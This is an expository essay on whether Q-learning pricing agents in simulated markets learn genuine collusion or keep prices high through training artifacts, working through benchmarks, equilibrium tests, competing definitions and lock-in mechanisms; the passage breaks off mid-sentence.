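# Telling learned strategy from training artifacts in multi-agent learning: the case of algorithmic pricing

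## The pricing experiments and the terms needed to judge them

Many firms let software set their prices. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) cites a 2015 count in which more than a third of the vendors of some 1,600 best-selling Amazon items had automated their pricing. Some pricing software learns by trial and error. It tries a price, records the profit and shifts toward the prices that earned more. When two competitors use such software, each program learns in a market that the other keeps changing. Computer scientists study such situations as multi-agent learning.

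In simulated markets, two pricing programs start with no knowledge of demand and no way to communicate, and each is set only to maximize its own profit. After several hundred thousand rounds, they settle on supracompetitive prices, meaning prices above those that firms would charge in the one-period competitive equilibrium. The same high prices could arise because each program has learned that a price cut provokes a costly response from the other, or because training stopped before either program learned that a cut would raise its profit.

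Early results gave reason to worry about the second explanation. In 2008, the computer scientists Waltman and Kaymak simulated firms whose learning programs chose how much to produce. The firms produced less than the competitive amount, which raised prices. But output fell even further when the programs were short-sighted and had no memory of past play, even though a program without memory cannot respond to a rival's moves. Calvano and colleagues took this as a sign that the earlier programs may have failed to learn an optimal strategy, and set out to show that their own had learned one.

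### The market

Much of the later dispute concerns the market that Calvano and colleagues built. Two firms sell similar products and pay a cost of 1 for every unit. In each period both choose a price at the same moment, consumers buy, the firms collect their profits, and the next period begins. Demand has no random component. It follows the logit formula, which economists often fit to real industries:

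$$q_1 = \frac{e^{(a-p_1)/\mu}}{e^{(a-p_1)/\mu} + e^{(a-p_2)/\mu} + 1}$$

Each product has a weight that shrinks as its price rises, and a firm's sales are its own weight divided by the sum of all the weights. The 1 in the denominator is the weight of buying nothing. The constant a, equal to 2 for both firms, is product quality. The constant μ, equal to 1/4, measures how different the two products seem to consumers. The closer μ is to zero, the more customers a small price cut wins from the other firm. Profit is the margin times the sales, (p − 1)q.

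*Artificial Collusion* (den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, 2022) gives the two prices used as benchmarks below. When both firms charge the competitive price, 1.4729, each earns 0.2229, and neither could earn more in that period by changing its own price alone. This price is well above cost because the products differ, so a firm that charges slightly more than its rival keeps some of its customers. The monopoly price, 1.9250, maximizes the firms' joint profit and gives each of them 0.3375, 51 percent more. At that price, consumers pay more and the share who buy nothing rises from about 6 to 27 percent.

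The agents can choose only from 15 prices, which run from 1.4277 to 1.9702 in steps of 0.0387. This grid starts slightly below the competitive price and ends slightly above the monopoly price, but contains neither exactly.

Researchers report outcomes on two scales, and it is easy to confuse them. The profit gain, Δ, rescales average profit so that 0 is the competitive profit and 1 the monopoly profit. The price index, CI, does the same with the average price:

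$$\Delta = \frac{\bar\pi - \pi^N}{\pi^M - \pi^N} \qquad\qquad CI = \frac{\bar p - p^N}{p^M - p^N}$$

Here N marks the competitive value and M the monopoly value. If both agents charge 1.776, the tenth price on the grid, each earns 0.3223, which gives a Δ of 0.87 but a CI of only 0.67. The profit curve is nearly flat close to the monopoly price, so agents can charge well below that price and still earn most of the monopoly profit. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos, 2026) uses "collusion index" for a ratio of profits, which corresponds to Δ, while other papers use the same name for the ratio of prices.

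Δ can be well above zero even when agents price almost competitively or at random. Calvano and colleagues point out that if the agents merely round the competitive price up to the next price on the grid, Δ is about 0.12. Since most of the grid lies above the competitive price, random pricing raises Δ further. Den Boer and colleagues calculate that two programs choosing their prices at random earn 0.2799 each on average, which is a Δ of about 0.50 without any learning. Random pricing doesn't account for a Δ of 0.85 among agents that have stopped choosing at random, but such a value should be compared with 0.50 as well as with zero.

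### How the agents learn

The agents use Q-learning, a method from 1989 for learning good decisions without a model of the environment. It is appealing for these experiments because it has few parameters, each with an economic meaning. It is unclear whether firms use it, so the experiments are a proof of concept. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) reports little evidence that Q-learning is widespread in actual pricing, and Klein (2018), in *Autonomous Algorithmic Collusion*, considers it unlikely that any commercial pricing software relies on it entirely.

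An agent's memory consists of the two prices from the last period, its own and its rival's. This pair is the state, and with 15 possible prices there are 15 × 15 = 225 states. For each state, the agent stores a number, called a Q-value, for each of the 15 prices it could charge next, which makes a table of 3,375 Q-values. Each Q-value estimates the total current and future profit the agent will earn if it charges that price in that state and afterwards always charges the price with the highest Q-value in the current state.

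The discount factor δ, set at 0.95, makes later profit count for less. A profit one period away is worth 95 percent of the same profit today, a profit two periods away is worth 0.95² of it, and so on. A constant profit forever is therefore worth 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20 times the profit of a single period.

After each period the agent changes exactly one number in its table, the one for the state s it was in and the price p it charged:

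$$Q_{\text{new}}(s,p) = (1-\alpha)\,Q_{\text{old}}(s,p) + \alpha\left[\pi + \delta \max_{p'} Q_{\text{old}}(s',p')\right]$$

The bracket contains the agent's new evidence, which is the profit π it has just earned plus the discounted value of the best price in the new state s′. The learning rate α, most often 0.15 in these experiments, sets how far the old estimate moves toward that evidence. The other 3,374 estimates stay the same, so an agent that never tries a price in some state never corrects its estimate for that price in that state.

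For this reason the agent must sometimes charge prices that look bad. Calvano and colleagues use a scheme that goes by the name of ε-greedy exploration. With probability ε the agent picks one of the 15 prices at random, and otherwise it makes the greedy choice, the price with the highest Q-value in the current state. The probability starts at 1 and fades with time t as

$$\varepsilon_t = e^{-\beta t}$$

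With β = 4 × 10⁻⁶, a value used throughout the literature, an agent still has a 67 percent chance of choosing at random after 100,000 periods and about a 2 percent chance after a million. Over the whole run, an agent visits each cell of its table about 20 times through random exploration alone.

In the standard set-up, each Q-value starts at 20 times the average profit its price would earn against a rival that prices at random, as the rival does at first. Den Boer and colleagues calculate that the best price against such a rival is 1.583, so this is the greedy choice in all 225 states before any learning.

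A session is one complete training run of a pair of agents from one random seed. Calvano and colleagues end a session when neither agent's greedy choice has changed in any state for 100,000 periods in a row, or after a billion periods if this never happens. Nearly all their sessions met the first condition, after 400,000 to several million periods. An evaluator can then switch off learning and exploration, which leaves the frozen policy, a fixed rule that assigns a price to each of the 225 states.

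Q-learning has been proven to find the optimal rule under mild conditions when a single learner faces an environment that does not change. The proofs do not extend to two learners, because each agent's best rule depends on what the other does, and the other is still experimenting and revising. Even after a session settles, either agent may not have found its best rule, so researchers have to check.

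### A version with two prices

The full market is too large to check by hand. With 15 prices the number of possible pairs of policies has 530 digits. Den Boer and colleagues therefore also study a version in which each firm has only two prices, the monopoly price and the competitive price. They label them C (for "comply") and D (for "defect"), and this small game will serve as the running example. The entries are the row firm's profit in one period:

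| | Rival charges C (1.9250) | Rival charges D (1.4729) |
|---|---|---|
| Firm charges C | R = 0.3375 | S = 0.1180 |
| Firm charges D | T = 0.3679 | P = 0.2229 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma because D earns more than C in the current period whatever the rival does, yet both firms earn more at (C,C) than at (D,D). The simplification somewhat reduces the gain from defecting. In the full market, a firm whose rival charges the monopoly price maximizes its one-period profit by cutting its price to about 1.66, which earns it 0.412, but the small game has neither that price nor that profit.

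It is small enough to follow one update of the table. By the starting rule, the value of C is 20 × (0.3375 + 0.1180)/2 = 4.555 in every state, and the value of D is 20 × (0.3679 + 0.2229)/2 = 5.908. Suppose that both firms charged C last period, and that by random exploration both charge C again. The agent earns 0.3375 and finds itself once more in the state (C,C), where the best available value is 5.908. Its estimate for C in that state becomes

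0.85 × 4.555 + 0.15 × (0.3375 + 0.95 × 5.908) = 4.764.

The estimate for C has risen by 0.209 but is still far below the estimate for D. It would take 22 such coincidences for C to overtake D if nothing else in the table changed, but in an actual session other entries do change. When the rival charges D against the agent's C, the agent earns only 0.1180 and its estimate for C falls again. When both charge D, the estimate for D falls, which narrows the gap. The agent's estimate for a price thus depends on what its rival happened to charge when the agent tried it.

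A policy in this game needs only four entries. The notation, again from den Boer and colleagues, is a string of four letters that gives the agent's action after (C,C), (C,D), (D,C) and (D,D), in that order, with the agent's own last price first. There are 16 such strategies and 256 pairs of them. Five matter here:

| Strategy | After (C,C) | After (C,D) | After (D,C) | After (D,D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
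| Always C | C | C | C | C |
| Always D | D | D | D | D |
| Grim trigger | C | D | D | D |
| Win-stay lose-shift | C | D | D | C |
| Tit-for-tat | C | D | C | D |

Grim trigger, CDDD, charges the high price until either firm deviates, then charges the low price forever. Win-stay lose-shift, CDDC, charges the high price if both firms charged the same price last period and the low price otherwise. Nowak and Sigmund popularized this rule in *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift* (1993), and many authors call it Pavlov. When two agents follow it and one cuts its price once, both charge the low price for the next period and then return to the high price. Tit-for-tat copies the rival's last price.

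Game theory provides the terms for judging such rules. A best response is a strategy that earns an agent the most it can against a given rival strategy. Two strategies form a Nash equilibrium if each is a best response to the other, so that neither agent could gain by changing its own strategy alone. If the game lasts a single period, (D,D) is the only Nash equilibrium. Repeating the game adds others, because a price cut in one period can now reduce an agent's profit in later periods.

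Two agents that stay at (C,C) forever earn 20 × 0.3375 = 6.75 each. If one of them cuts its price against a grim trigger, it earns 0.3679 once and at most 0.2229 per period from then on, for a total of at most 4.60. Against win-stay lose-shift, an agent that cuts its price once and then returns to the rule earns 0.3679, then 0.2229, then 0.3375 forever, for a total of 6.67. This is just over one percent less than it would earn by staying at (C,C), and the cut remains unprofitable as long as δ exceeds 0.2653.

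Subgame perfection is stricter than Nash equilibrium because it requires the strategies to be best responses to each other from every state onward, including states that the two agents would never reach if both followed their rules. This excludes threats that an agent would be better off not carrying out. For example, two tit-for-tat agents with δ = 0.95 are in Nash equilibrium at the high price, but their strategies are not subgame perfect. Neither can earn more by cutting its price. But if one of them slips and charges D once, its partner must retaliate, and the two then take turns undercutting each other. The resulting stream of alternating profits is worth 4.92 to the partner, compared with 6.75 if it had overlooked the slip.

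Den Boer and colleagues checked all 256 pairs of strategies and found no asymmetric equilibria. Among pairs in which both agents use the same strategy, only always D, grim trigger and win-stay lose-shift pass the stricter test at this discount factor. *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bertrand, Duque and colleagues, 2023) lists the same three for the prisoner's dilemma with one period of memory. So competitive pricing and two kinds of high pricing are all stable once agents reach them, and the course of learning determines which one they reach.

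### The result of 2020 and its two readings

Calvano and colleagues trained pairs of agents in 1,000 sessions at each of 10,000 parameter settings, which combined 100 learning rates (α) between 0.025 and 0.25 with 100 values of β between 0 and 2 × 10⁻⁵. The average profit gain was between 70 and 90 percent across the grid, and 85 percent at the setting they examine most closely, α = 0.15 and β = 4 × 10⁻⁶. Just under two thirds of the sessions at that setting ended with both agents charging constant prices, and the rest ended in a repeating cycle, usually of two periods. The profit gain was 64 percent with three firms and 56 percent with four.

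The high prices themselves are hardly in dispute. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, rebuilt the market, trained 1,024 pairs for two million periods each and measured an average CI of 0.668. The CI is measured on prices, and this value corresponds to a profit gain of about 85%, as the example of the price 1.776 indicates. Klein also found supracompetitive prices when the two firms take turns setting prices.

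The dispute is about why the prices stay high. Calvano and colleagues (2020) wrote that high prices alone do not prove collusion, and they based their case on a further experiment in which they forced one agent to undercut the other and saw the other lower its price in response. They concluded that the agents had learned to punish. In *Algorithmic collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023) distinguished genuine from spurious collusion. In genuine collusion, a learned reward-punishment scheme sustains high prices. An agent following it keeps its price high while its rival does, and responds to a departure in a way that makes departing unprofitable. In spurious collusion, high prices persist because the agents failed to find a profitable price cut. They classed their own 2020 agents as genuinely colluding.

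Others have disagreed, for different reasons. Den Boer and colleagues argue that the 2020 simulations do not establish that collusive equilibria sustain the prices, and that the algorithm gives no reason for alarm. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso accept the finding of high prices but reject the finding of punishment. Chica, Guo and Lerman (2025), in *Learning to Charge More*, prove for a related form of Q-learning that firms can, with positive probability, lock in a high price because they never learn that undercutting is profitable. The proof shows that the spurious reading is possible, but not how often it is correct in the 2020 market, where agents explore differently and for a very long time.

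The answer also matters outside the simulations. Calvano and colleagues argue that firms would soon discard software that grossly fails to optimize, so spurious collusion would hardly concern competition authorities, whereas prices that rest on near-optimal play could last. The first half of this argument seems too quick, because a firm can discard its software for missing a profitable price cut only if somebody at the firm notices the missed opportunity, and high profits give people there little reason to look.

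The two-price game has exact examples of both possibilities. Two agents that both play CDDC, win-stay lose-shift, charge 1.925 in every period and have a profit gain of 1, and either would lose by cutting its price. Two agents that both play CCCC have the same prices and profit gain, but either could raise its discounted profit from 6.75 to 7.36, about 9 percent, by switching to D for good, while its partner kept charging the monopoly price.

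## What a claim of learned collusion asserts

The claim that two pricing agents "learned to collude" may mean several different things. It is true on almost any reading if both agents play win-stay lose-shift, but if they always charge the monopoly price, it is true only if collusion just means high prices. Researchers in this dispute often defend and attack different claims under the same name. The table lists seven such claims, roughly from weakest to strongest.

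| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Prices are high | Average prices or profits after training, next to those of competitive play and of random pricing |
| An agent's price depends on what its rival did | The frozen policy, or a record of the agent's prices after the rival changes its own |
| One particular price cut does not pay | A run in which the evaluator forces that cut and adds up the discounted profits |
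| No departure pays at the prices the agents actually charge | The best possible reply to the partner's frozen policy, starting from those prices |
| No departure pays from any state | The same calculation from all 225 states |
| The agent carries its rule to new opponents | Play against agents from other sessions or of other types |
| Firms would choose this algorithm | Profits over the whole period of use, against rivals that may use other algorithms |

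An agent can respond to its rival's price without punishing price cuts. In the two-price game, an agent that plays CCCD responds to its rival's price only after charging D itself. If the rival cuts its price while both are at C, the agent keeps charging C, so the rival can undercut it forever.

It takes more to show that a price cut is unprofitable, and even this can mislead. Suppose agent A always charges C and agent B plays grim trigger. Both keep charging the monopoly price and earn 6.75 each. If the evaluator forces A to cut its price once, B charges D from then on while A returns to C, and A's total falls to 0.3679 + 0.95 × 20 × 0.1180 = 2.61. The cut looks severely punished, but this test misses that B could earn 7.36 by switching to D permanently, because A never responds. The evaluator therefore has to force cuts on both agents and, in the full market, vary the size and length of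 the cuts.

Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, reports that learned punishments made one-period price cuts unprofitable in 36 percent of simulations. Where punishments did not support the high prices, profitable departures typically gained only hundredths of a percent. A strict yes-or-no test would group those simulations with two agents that always charge C, even though each of those agents forgoes about 9 percent. It seems better to report the size of the best-response gain (the missed profit) than only whether it exceeds zero.

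Two agents are in Nash equilibrium if neither can profit by departing from the prices they actually charge. Two tit-for-tat agents meet this condition but fail a stricter one, subgame perfection, which also covers states the agents never reach. Q-learners have difficulty meeting it because they visit few of the 225 states once exploration has faded, and a poor choice in a state they never reach does not reduce their profits. Failing subgame perfection is weak evidence against collusion unless the poor choices occur in the states that follow a price cut, where the punishment would have to take place.

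None of this shows how an agent fares against other rivals. *Robust Algorithmic Collusion* (2022) reports that when agents moved from training to a testing environment, collusion consistently broke down and they played the one-period equilibrium. A firm choosing its software must also consider what its rivals might choose, and den Boer and colleagues found that a Q-learner's rival can earn more with Exp3, a simple and well-known learning rule. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) classifies earlier studies partly by whether the designers' parameter choices form a Nash equilibrium.

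### Competing definitions

Many economists follow Joseph Harrington, who in 2018 defined collusion by the strategies behind the prices. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2026) quotes his definition, under which firms collude when their strategies "embody a reward–punishment scheme." This requires much more than high prices, but it doesn't explicitly require each firm's strategy to be the best possible reply to its rivals' strategies.

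The definition excludes prices that better software would undo, and it also gives regulators conduct to look for. The economist Mallesh Pai says in Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025) that without "some notion of a threat or an agreement" a regulator can hardly object to prices that merely feel wrong.

The split between genuine and spurious collusion builds on Harrington's definition. Calvano and colleagues identify two cases where lasting high prices can only be spurious collusion. Agents without memory cannot respond to past prices, and agents with a discount factor near zero give almost no weight to a future response, so competitive pricing is the only equilibrium. When agents have memory and are patient, collusion can be either kind, so the evaluator has to examine their behaviour.

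The split works less well for mixed pairs. In the example above, a genuine threat makes a price cut unprofitable for A, while B keeps its price high by mistake.

Den Boer and colleagues require agents to play best responses to each other as well as show a pattern of reward and punishment. In their view, agents that show the pattern without playing best responses are colluding by mistake. They therefore measure collusion by the share of sessions that end in an equilibrium with a reward-punishment scheme. This leaves open whether the agents must be able to return to the high price after an accidental deviation, which grim trigger never does. If they must, only win-stay lose-shift qualifies in the two-price game.

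For a practical threat to competition they add five requirements:

- Demand should be random.
- The firms should not know the demand function, and so should not use it to set the price range or the starting values.
- The study should measure gains by the firms' actual objective.
- The firms should not have to start their algorithms in synchrony.
- The algorithm should also perform well against reasonable competitive alternatives.

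They consider performance against alternatives crucial, because it is easy to write a program that keeps prices high against a copy of itself. An algorithm that passes would probably need a collusive part, a competitive part and a way to switch between them depending on the opponent. In the journal version of their paper, den Boer and colleagues accept that Q-learning can learn collusive equilibria, but only on timescales irrelevant to the firm. They add that two firms would seem to need an explicit cartel agreement to use the same algorithm, settings and price range and to start at the same moment.

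These conditions are sensible for deciding whether a competition authority should worry, but too strict for deciding what a given pair of agents has learned. Two agents could learn to punish price cuts in exactly the right way even if their market is artificial, with no randomness and a synchronized start.

Other researchers define collusion by outcomes. Bichler and colleagues adopt a definition from a 2024 survey by Ibrahim Abada and co-authors, under which algorithmic collusion is any persistent supracompetitive outcome that learning algorithms produce without human design. The argument for this definition is that consumers pay the higher price whatever policy produced it. The definition also covers algorithms with no memory of past prices, to which Harrington's cannot apply. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (2026) uses "collusion" more broadly still, for undesired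 cooperation between autonomous agents in general.

The drawback of the broad usage is that it gives different mechanisms the same name. Conjeaud and colleagues count at least three. Firms may estimate demand as if they had no competitors and so set their prices too high. Agents with memory may learn reward-punishment schemes. Agents without memory may drift into high prices together, which is the spurious case. A better demand model would address the first problem and more exploration might address the third, but neither remedy targets a working punishment scheme. A study that defines collusion by prices can show that consumers are harmed without showing what the agents learned.

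The disagreement was still unresolved in late 2026. In *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), the signature of tacit collusion is a pattern in which Q-learners punish a price cut and then return to the high price. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026), from the same month, calls the finding contested and notes a debate about what such responses are evidence of.

### Why a high score proves little

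The profit gain Δ is a natural measure of collusion under an outcome-based definition but a poor one under the others, because two agents that always charge the monopoly price get a perfect score even though neither would punish the other for cutting its price. Trained agents can also score high without a punishment scheme. In two-price simulations by den Boer and colleagues, both firms were charging the high price about 75 percent of the time by the end, but only about 43 percent of sessions had reached an equilibrium with a reward-punishment scheme.

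Random pricing shows how much of the score can come from the set-up. A uniformly random price averages the midpoint of the standard grid, 1.699, and a firm's profit over all 225 price pairs averages 0.2799, so

$$\Delta = \frac{0.2799 - 0.2229}{0.3375 - 0.2229} = \frac{0.0570}{0.1146} \approx 0.50$$

Two agents that both charged 1.699 in every period would earn 0.3039 each, a Δ of 0.71. Random pricing earns less because the two prices rarely match and most customers buy from the cheaper firm, at the lower margin. Δ can therefore rise from 0.50 to 0.71 because the agents stop varying their prices, with no increase in the average price.

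The 0.50 depends on where the grid lies. Den Boer and colleagues repeated the calculation for two sets of 15 prices centred on the competitive price:

| Price range | Average price | Average profit | Δ of random pricing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 1.4277 to 1.9702 | 1.6990 | 0.2799 | 0.50 |
| Centred, 1.0591 to 1.8867 | 1.4729 | 0.1723 | −0.44 |
| Centred, 1.0208 to 1.9250 | 1.4729 | 0.1645 | −0.51 |

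On the centred ranges, the average price equals the competitive price, but profits are lower than under competition because a firm that happens to price near cost earns almost nothing and takes customers from its rival. The same random behaviour scores 0.50 on one grid and −0.51 on another, a difference as large as the gap between competition and monopoly.

Den Boer and colleagues argue that firms that don't know demand have no obvious reason to experiment with a price range mostly above the competitive price. That is fair, but such firms couldn't centre a range on the competitive price either, since they don't know it. Neither grid is neutral, so a study should report the random baseline for the one it uses.

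The grid also affects agents that have finished learning. When den Boer and colleagues raised the discount factor toward 1 on the standard grid, Δ declined but stayed between 0.70 and 0.90, a level they attribute to the choice of prices. Δ fell much further on a centred grid. In the two-price game, the share of sessions ending in a collusive equilibrium fell to zero.

Their other objection is that Δ counts only profits earned after the agents have settled. With δ = 0.95, all profits after period 165 contribute less than 0.1 percent of a firm's total discounted profit, while training takes at least 400,000 periods. In the first 165 periods, an agent makes less than one greedy choice on average, even with the fastest-fading exploration in the 2020 experiments. Measured by discounted profit, the firm's gain is therefore that of random pricing, which is 0.50 on the standard grid and negative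 on the centred ones.

Calvano and colleagues acknowledged in 2020 that learning was slow, and suggested that firms could train their agents before using them. Den Boer and colleagues reply that a firm can learn its customers' demand only in the actual market. This is a serious objection to the idea that firms would choose Q-learning, but it doesn't affect whether the trained policies punish price cuts.

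Δ is more useful once an evaluator knows that a pair of strategies is in equilibrium, because it then measures how far the equilibrium raises profits. *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (2026) uses Δ this way in a setting where all the Nash equilibria are known. It scores each equilibrium by its profits and looks for features of the strategies' graphs that correlate with the score. Three of these features have correlations between 0.57 and 0.67 in absolute value.

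### High prices without threats

Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*, prove that high prices can last even when no threat sustains them and no seller is missing a profitable price cut. The genuine/spurious split omits such cases, since it explains lasting high prices only by a threat or a missed cut.

In their basic model, two sellers with no costs choose from evenly spaced prices between 0 and 1. The buyer buys from the cheaper seller, and the sellers split the sale if their prices are equal. The monopoly price is 1, and the competitive price is at most two price steps above 0. One seller, the learner, uses a no-regret algorithm. Whatever the rival does, it earns, on average over the long run, at least as much as the best fixed price in hindsight would have. The other seller, the optimizer, may use any policy that earns at least as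 much against the learner as choosing prices uniformly at random would.

The simplest case is an optimizer that prices at random in every round and ignores the learner. If the grid is fine, a learner that charges p makes the sale with probability of about 1 − p and earns p(1 − p) on average. This is largest at p = 1/2, which is the price the learner ends up charging. The optimizer then makes the sale when its own price is below 1/2, which happens in half the rounds. Its average price in those rounds is 1/4, so it earns 1/8 per round, while the learner earns 1/4. The buyer pays 3/8 on average, in a market where competition would push the price close to zero.

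The theorem covers every policy that does at least this well for the optimizer. It also shows that the learner shares in the profits. If the optimizer earns an average of c per round, it must charge c/2 or more in at least a fraction c/2 of the rounds. The learner could then have earned at least c²/8 per round by always charging c/2. Because of the no-regret property, it does at least that well in the long run.

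The proof guarantees only small amounts, such as 6/625 per round for the random pricer. But when Arunachaleswaran and colleagues computed the optimizer's best fixed distribution of prices for grids of up to 200 steps, the buyer paid about 2/e (0.74) of the monopoly price.

This number comes from a short calculation with continuous prices. The optimizer randomizes its price so that it exceeds p with probability c/p, for every p between c and 1. The learner then earns c at any price in that range, so a tiny adjustment by the optimizer can make the highest price the learner's best choice. When the learner prices just below 1, the optimizer usually undercuts it and earns c ln(1/c). The optimizer's earnings are largest at c = 1/e, where each seller earns 1/e, or about 0.37.

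The learner's algorithm may also have the stronger property of no swap regret, which means that the seller could not have gained in hindsight even by replacing every use of one price with another. In that case, the two algorithms are also in approximate equilibrium, so neither seller could gain more than a vanishing amount per round by switching to any other algorithm. Neither seller is therefore failing to optimize, and the optimizer cannot be making a threat, because its prices never depend on the learner's.

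The result assumes that total demand is fixed, so high prices drive no buyers away, and that each seller observes the probabilities with which the other chooses its prices. The proofs extend to a logit market if buyers are sensitive enough to price differences and still cannot choose to buy nothing. The result also requires the two sellers to use different kinds of algorithm. If both use no-swap-regret algorithms, prices converge to the competitive level. The same holds in the basic model if both use mean-based algorithms, a common type that rarely chooses a price whose past average profit is clearly worse than another's. Bichler and colleagues prove a related result for mean-based algorithms under several forms of demand.

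The computer scientist Jason Hartline denies that this is collusion. "Collusion is a two-way thing," he told Quanta Magazine, and a single seller must be able to refuse to take part. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (2025) adds that a regulator could exclude such cases by auditing each seller for calibrated regret, also called swap regret, because the optimizer would fail the audit.

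The example with continuous prices shows why it would fail. The learner keeps charging just under 1, so in hindsight the optimizer could have earned almost 1 per round, instead of 0.37, by always charging a price slightly below that. But the learner would then have followed its price down. Regret is calculated as if the rival's past prices were fixed, while a best reply allows for the rival's reaction. A seller can therefore have large regret and still be playing the best possible strategy. Aaron Roth, a co-author of the paper, points out that a seller can also have regret by being "kind of dumb", which has not historically been illegal.

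The same example casts some doubt on the phrase "without threats". The optimizer avoids steady undercutting because the learner would respond with lower prices. Nobody designed that response as a deterrent, and Arunachaleswaran and colleagues claim only that neither algorithm explicitly encodes a threat. But the response still deters steady undercutting, as a punishment would. The result is therefore better evidence that high prices can be sustained without deliberate retaliation than that they can be sustained without any response at all.

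It also requires a learner that keeps learning. When both policies are frozen and neither responds to the other's price, neither agent can influence the prices it faces, so its best reply is whatever earns the most in the current period. If both agents played their best replies, they would charge competitive prices, to within a grid step. High prices between unresponsive frozen policies therefore still mean that at least one agent is missing a profitable price cut. If the software keeps learning in the market, the evaluator also has to examine the learning algorithm.

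## How training alone can keep prices high

Researchers have described several ways training can keep agents from finding a profitable price cut or valuing it correctly. Each leaves traces in the training record or the finished Q-tables.

### Lock-in when exploration ends

Once a Q-learner stops exploring, it charges only the price with the highest estimated value in each state, and its estimates for the other prices stay the same even if they are wrong. Chica and colleagues point to a 1974 result by the economist Michael Rothschild that shows the same problem. A seller who must learn demand by trying prices may settle permanently on one that isn't the most profitable, even if the seller experiments optimally.

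Chica and colleagues study any number of firms that remember last period's prices. Until a deadline, each firm draws its price at random, with better odds for prices that have higher Q-values. After the deadline it always makes the greedy choice, though it keeps updating its table. The theorem names two conditions on the tables at the deadline. If every firm's table meets them, all firms charge the high price from then on:

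- Ranking condition: the high price has the highest Q-value, both in the state the firms have just reached and in the state where all of them charged the high price last period.
- Level condition: in the state where all of them charged the high price, no other price has a Q-value above the total a firm earns by charging the high price forever.

In the two-price game that total is 6.75. While both agents charge C, their estimates for C keep moving toward 6.75. An agent will eventually try D if its estimate for D is above 6.75, because that estimate will become the highest. If the estimate is below 6.75, the agent never tests that estimate again.

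Neither condition depends on what a price cut would actually earn, so the theorem covers both genuine and spurious collusion. The Q-value for a cut may be low because the agent tried cuts many times and its rival's responses made them unprofitable, or because the agent never tried one. Chica and colleagues extend the result to ε-greedy exploration that fades fast enough, as in the 2020 experiments. They associate low values after long exploration with learned punishment, which seems a little too strong, because an agent may have revised a Q-value many times and still have it wrong if its rival was also exploring and has since changed its policy.

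To assess how likely firms are to meet these conditions if they start with no information, Chica and colleagues set every Q-value to zero and calculate the probability of a single path, on which every firm draws the high price in every period before the deadline. The smallest case is the two-price game with two periods of exploration. Suppose both agents charged D before the start. All their Q-values are zero, so each draws C with probability 1/2. If both draw C, they reach the state (C,C), where all Q-values are still zero, and each again draws C with probability 1/2. If both draw C again, each agent's estimate for C in that state rises from 0 to 0.15 × 0.3375 ≈ 0.051. Exploration then ends. The estimate for D is still zero, so both agents charge C in every later period, and their estimates for C climb toward 6.75 while those for D stay at zero. The joint probability of the four draws is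 (1/2)⁴ = 1/16.

For n identical firms, m alternative prices and a deadline at period T, the bound is

$$\Pr(\text{lock-in}) \;\ge\; \prod_{t=1}^{T-1}\left(\frac{1}{1+m\,e^{-y_t/\tau_t}}\right)^{n}$$

Here y_t is a lower limit on the Q-value that the high price has reached by period t. It is zero in the first two periods and then grows. The temperature τ_t measures how evenly a firm spreads its random draws. With 15 prices and two firms, the first two periods reduce the bound to 1/15⁴, or one in 50,625, and every further period of exploration lowers it. The true probability is higher, since many other paths also end in lock-in, but the theorem does not show how much higher.

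The same argument works for the competitive price. Two agents with all-zero tables also have a 1/16 chance of drawing D twice each and then charging 1.4729 forever. If lock-in after short exploration explains an experiment's results, sessions that differ only in the random seed should settle at quite different prices. Chica and colleagues also prove that randomly drawn starting values alone can decide the outcome, but only if the learning rates used during exploration add up to less than 1/4. At the usual α of 0.15, the sum exceeds that limit after two periods of exploration.

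Lopes de Moraes and De Losso describe a similar process in the full market, which they call the visitation funnel. As exploration fades, the agents visit fewer cells of their tables, and the rest keep their starting values or reflect a handful of visits. To test this account, they made the price grid finer but kept the training length the same. With 200 prices instead of 15, each table has eight million cells instead of 3,375, so two million periods of training can update at most a quarter of them. The average CI fell from 0.64 with 15 prices to 0.33 with 50, 0.24 with 100 and 0.23 with 200. The standard deviation across pairs fell from 0.13 to below 0.003.

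They had predicted this decline because they expected agents to need many visits to build up coordination. But the decline limits how far a lack of exploration can explain high prices, because prices were lowest where agents had explored the smallest share of their tables. A CI of 0.24 corresponds to a price of about 1.58, which is the best price against a rival that prices at random and so the greedy choice in the standard starting table. If the tables started from the standard values, the agents on the finest grids may hardly have moved from their first choice, which would also explain why nearly all pairs ended at the same price. Agents on the standard grid reach a CI of 0.67, so they must have learned something, though not necessarily to punish.

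### Estimates that move together

Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, show how two agents can keep returning to high prices when neither remembers the other's price. They call the mechanism spontaneous coupling. An agent without memory has one Q-value for each price, so in the two-price game it has two, Q(C) and Q(D).

Take δ = 0, so that only current profit counts, and α = 0.15. Suppose both agents have Q(C) = 0.30 and Q(D) = 0.34. Both charge D and earn 0.2229, less than they expected, so Q(D) falls:

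0.85 × 0.34 + 0.15 × 0.2229 = 0.322

Q(D) falls to 0.308 and then 0.295 over the next two periods. It is now below Q(C), so both agents switch to C at once. They earn 0.3375, which raises Q(C), and they keep playing C.

In every one of these periods, each agent would have earned more from D than from C, whatever the other charged. The agents don't learn this because they switch prices together. Each updates Q(C) almost only when its rival also charges C, so Q(C) stays close to 0.3375. Q(C) would fall if an agent tried C while its rival charged D, because the agent would earn only 0.1180. Starting from 0.30, Q(C) would need four such trials in a row to fall below 0.2229, the level toward which Q(D) falls while both charge D. But an agent that explores 10 percent of the time, picking each price in half of those cases, has only a 14 percent chance of trying C even once during the three periods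 at D.

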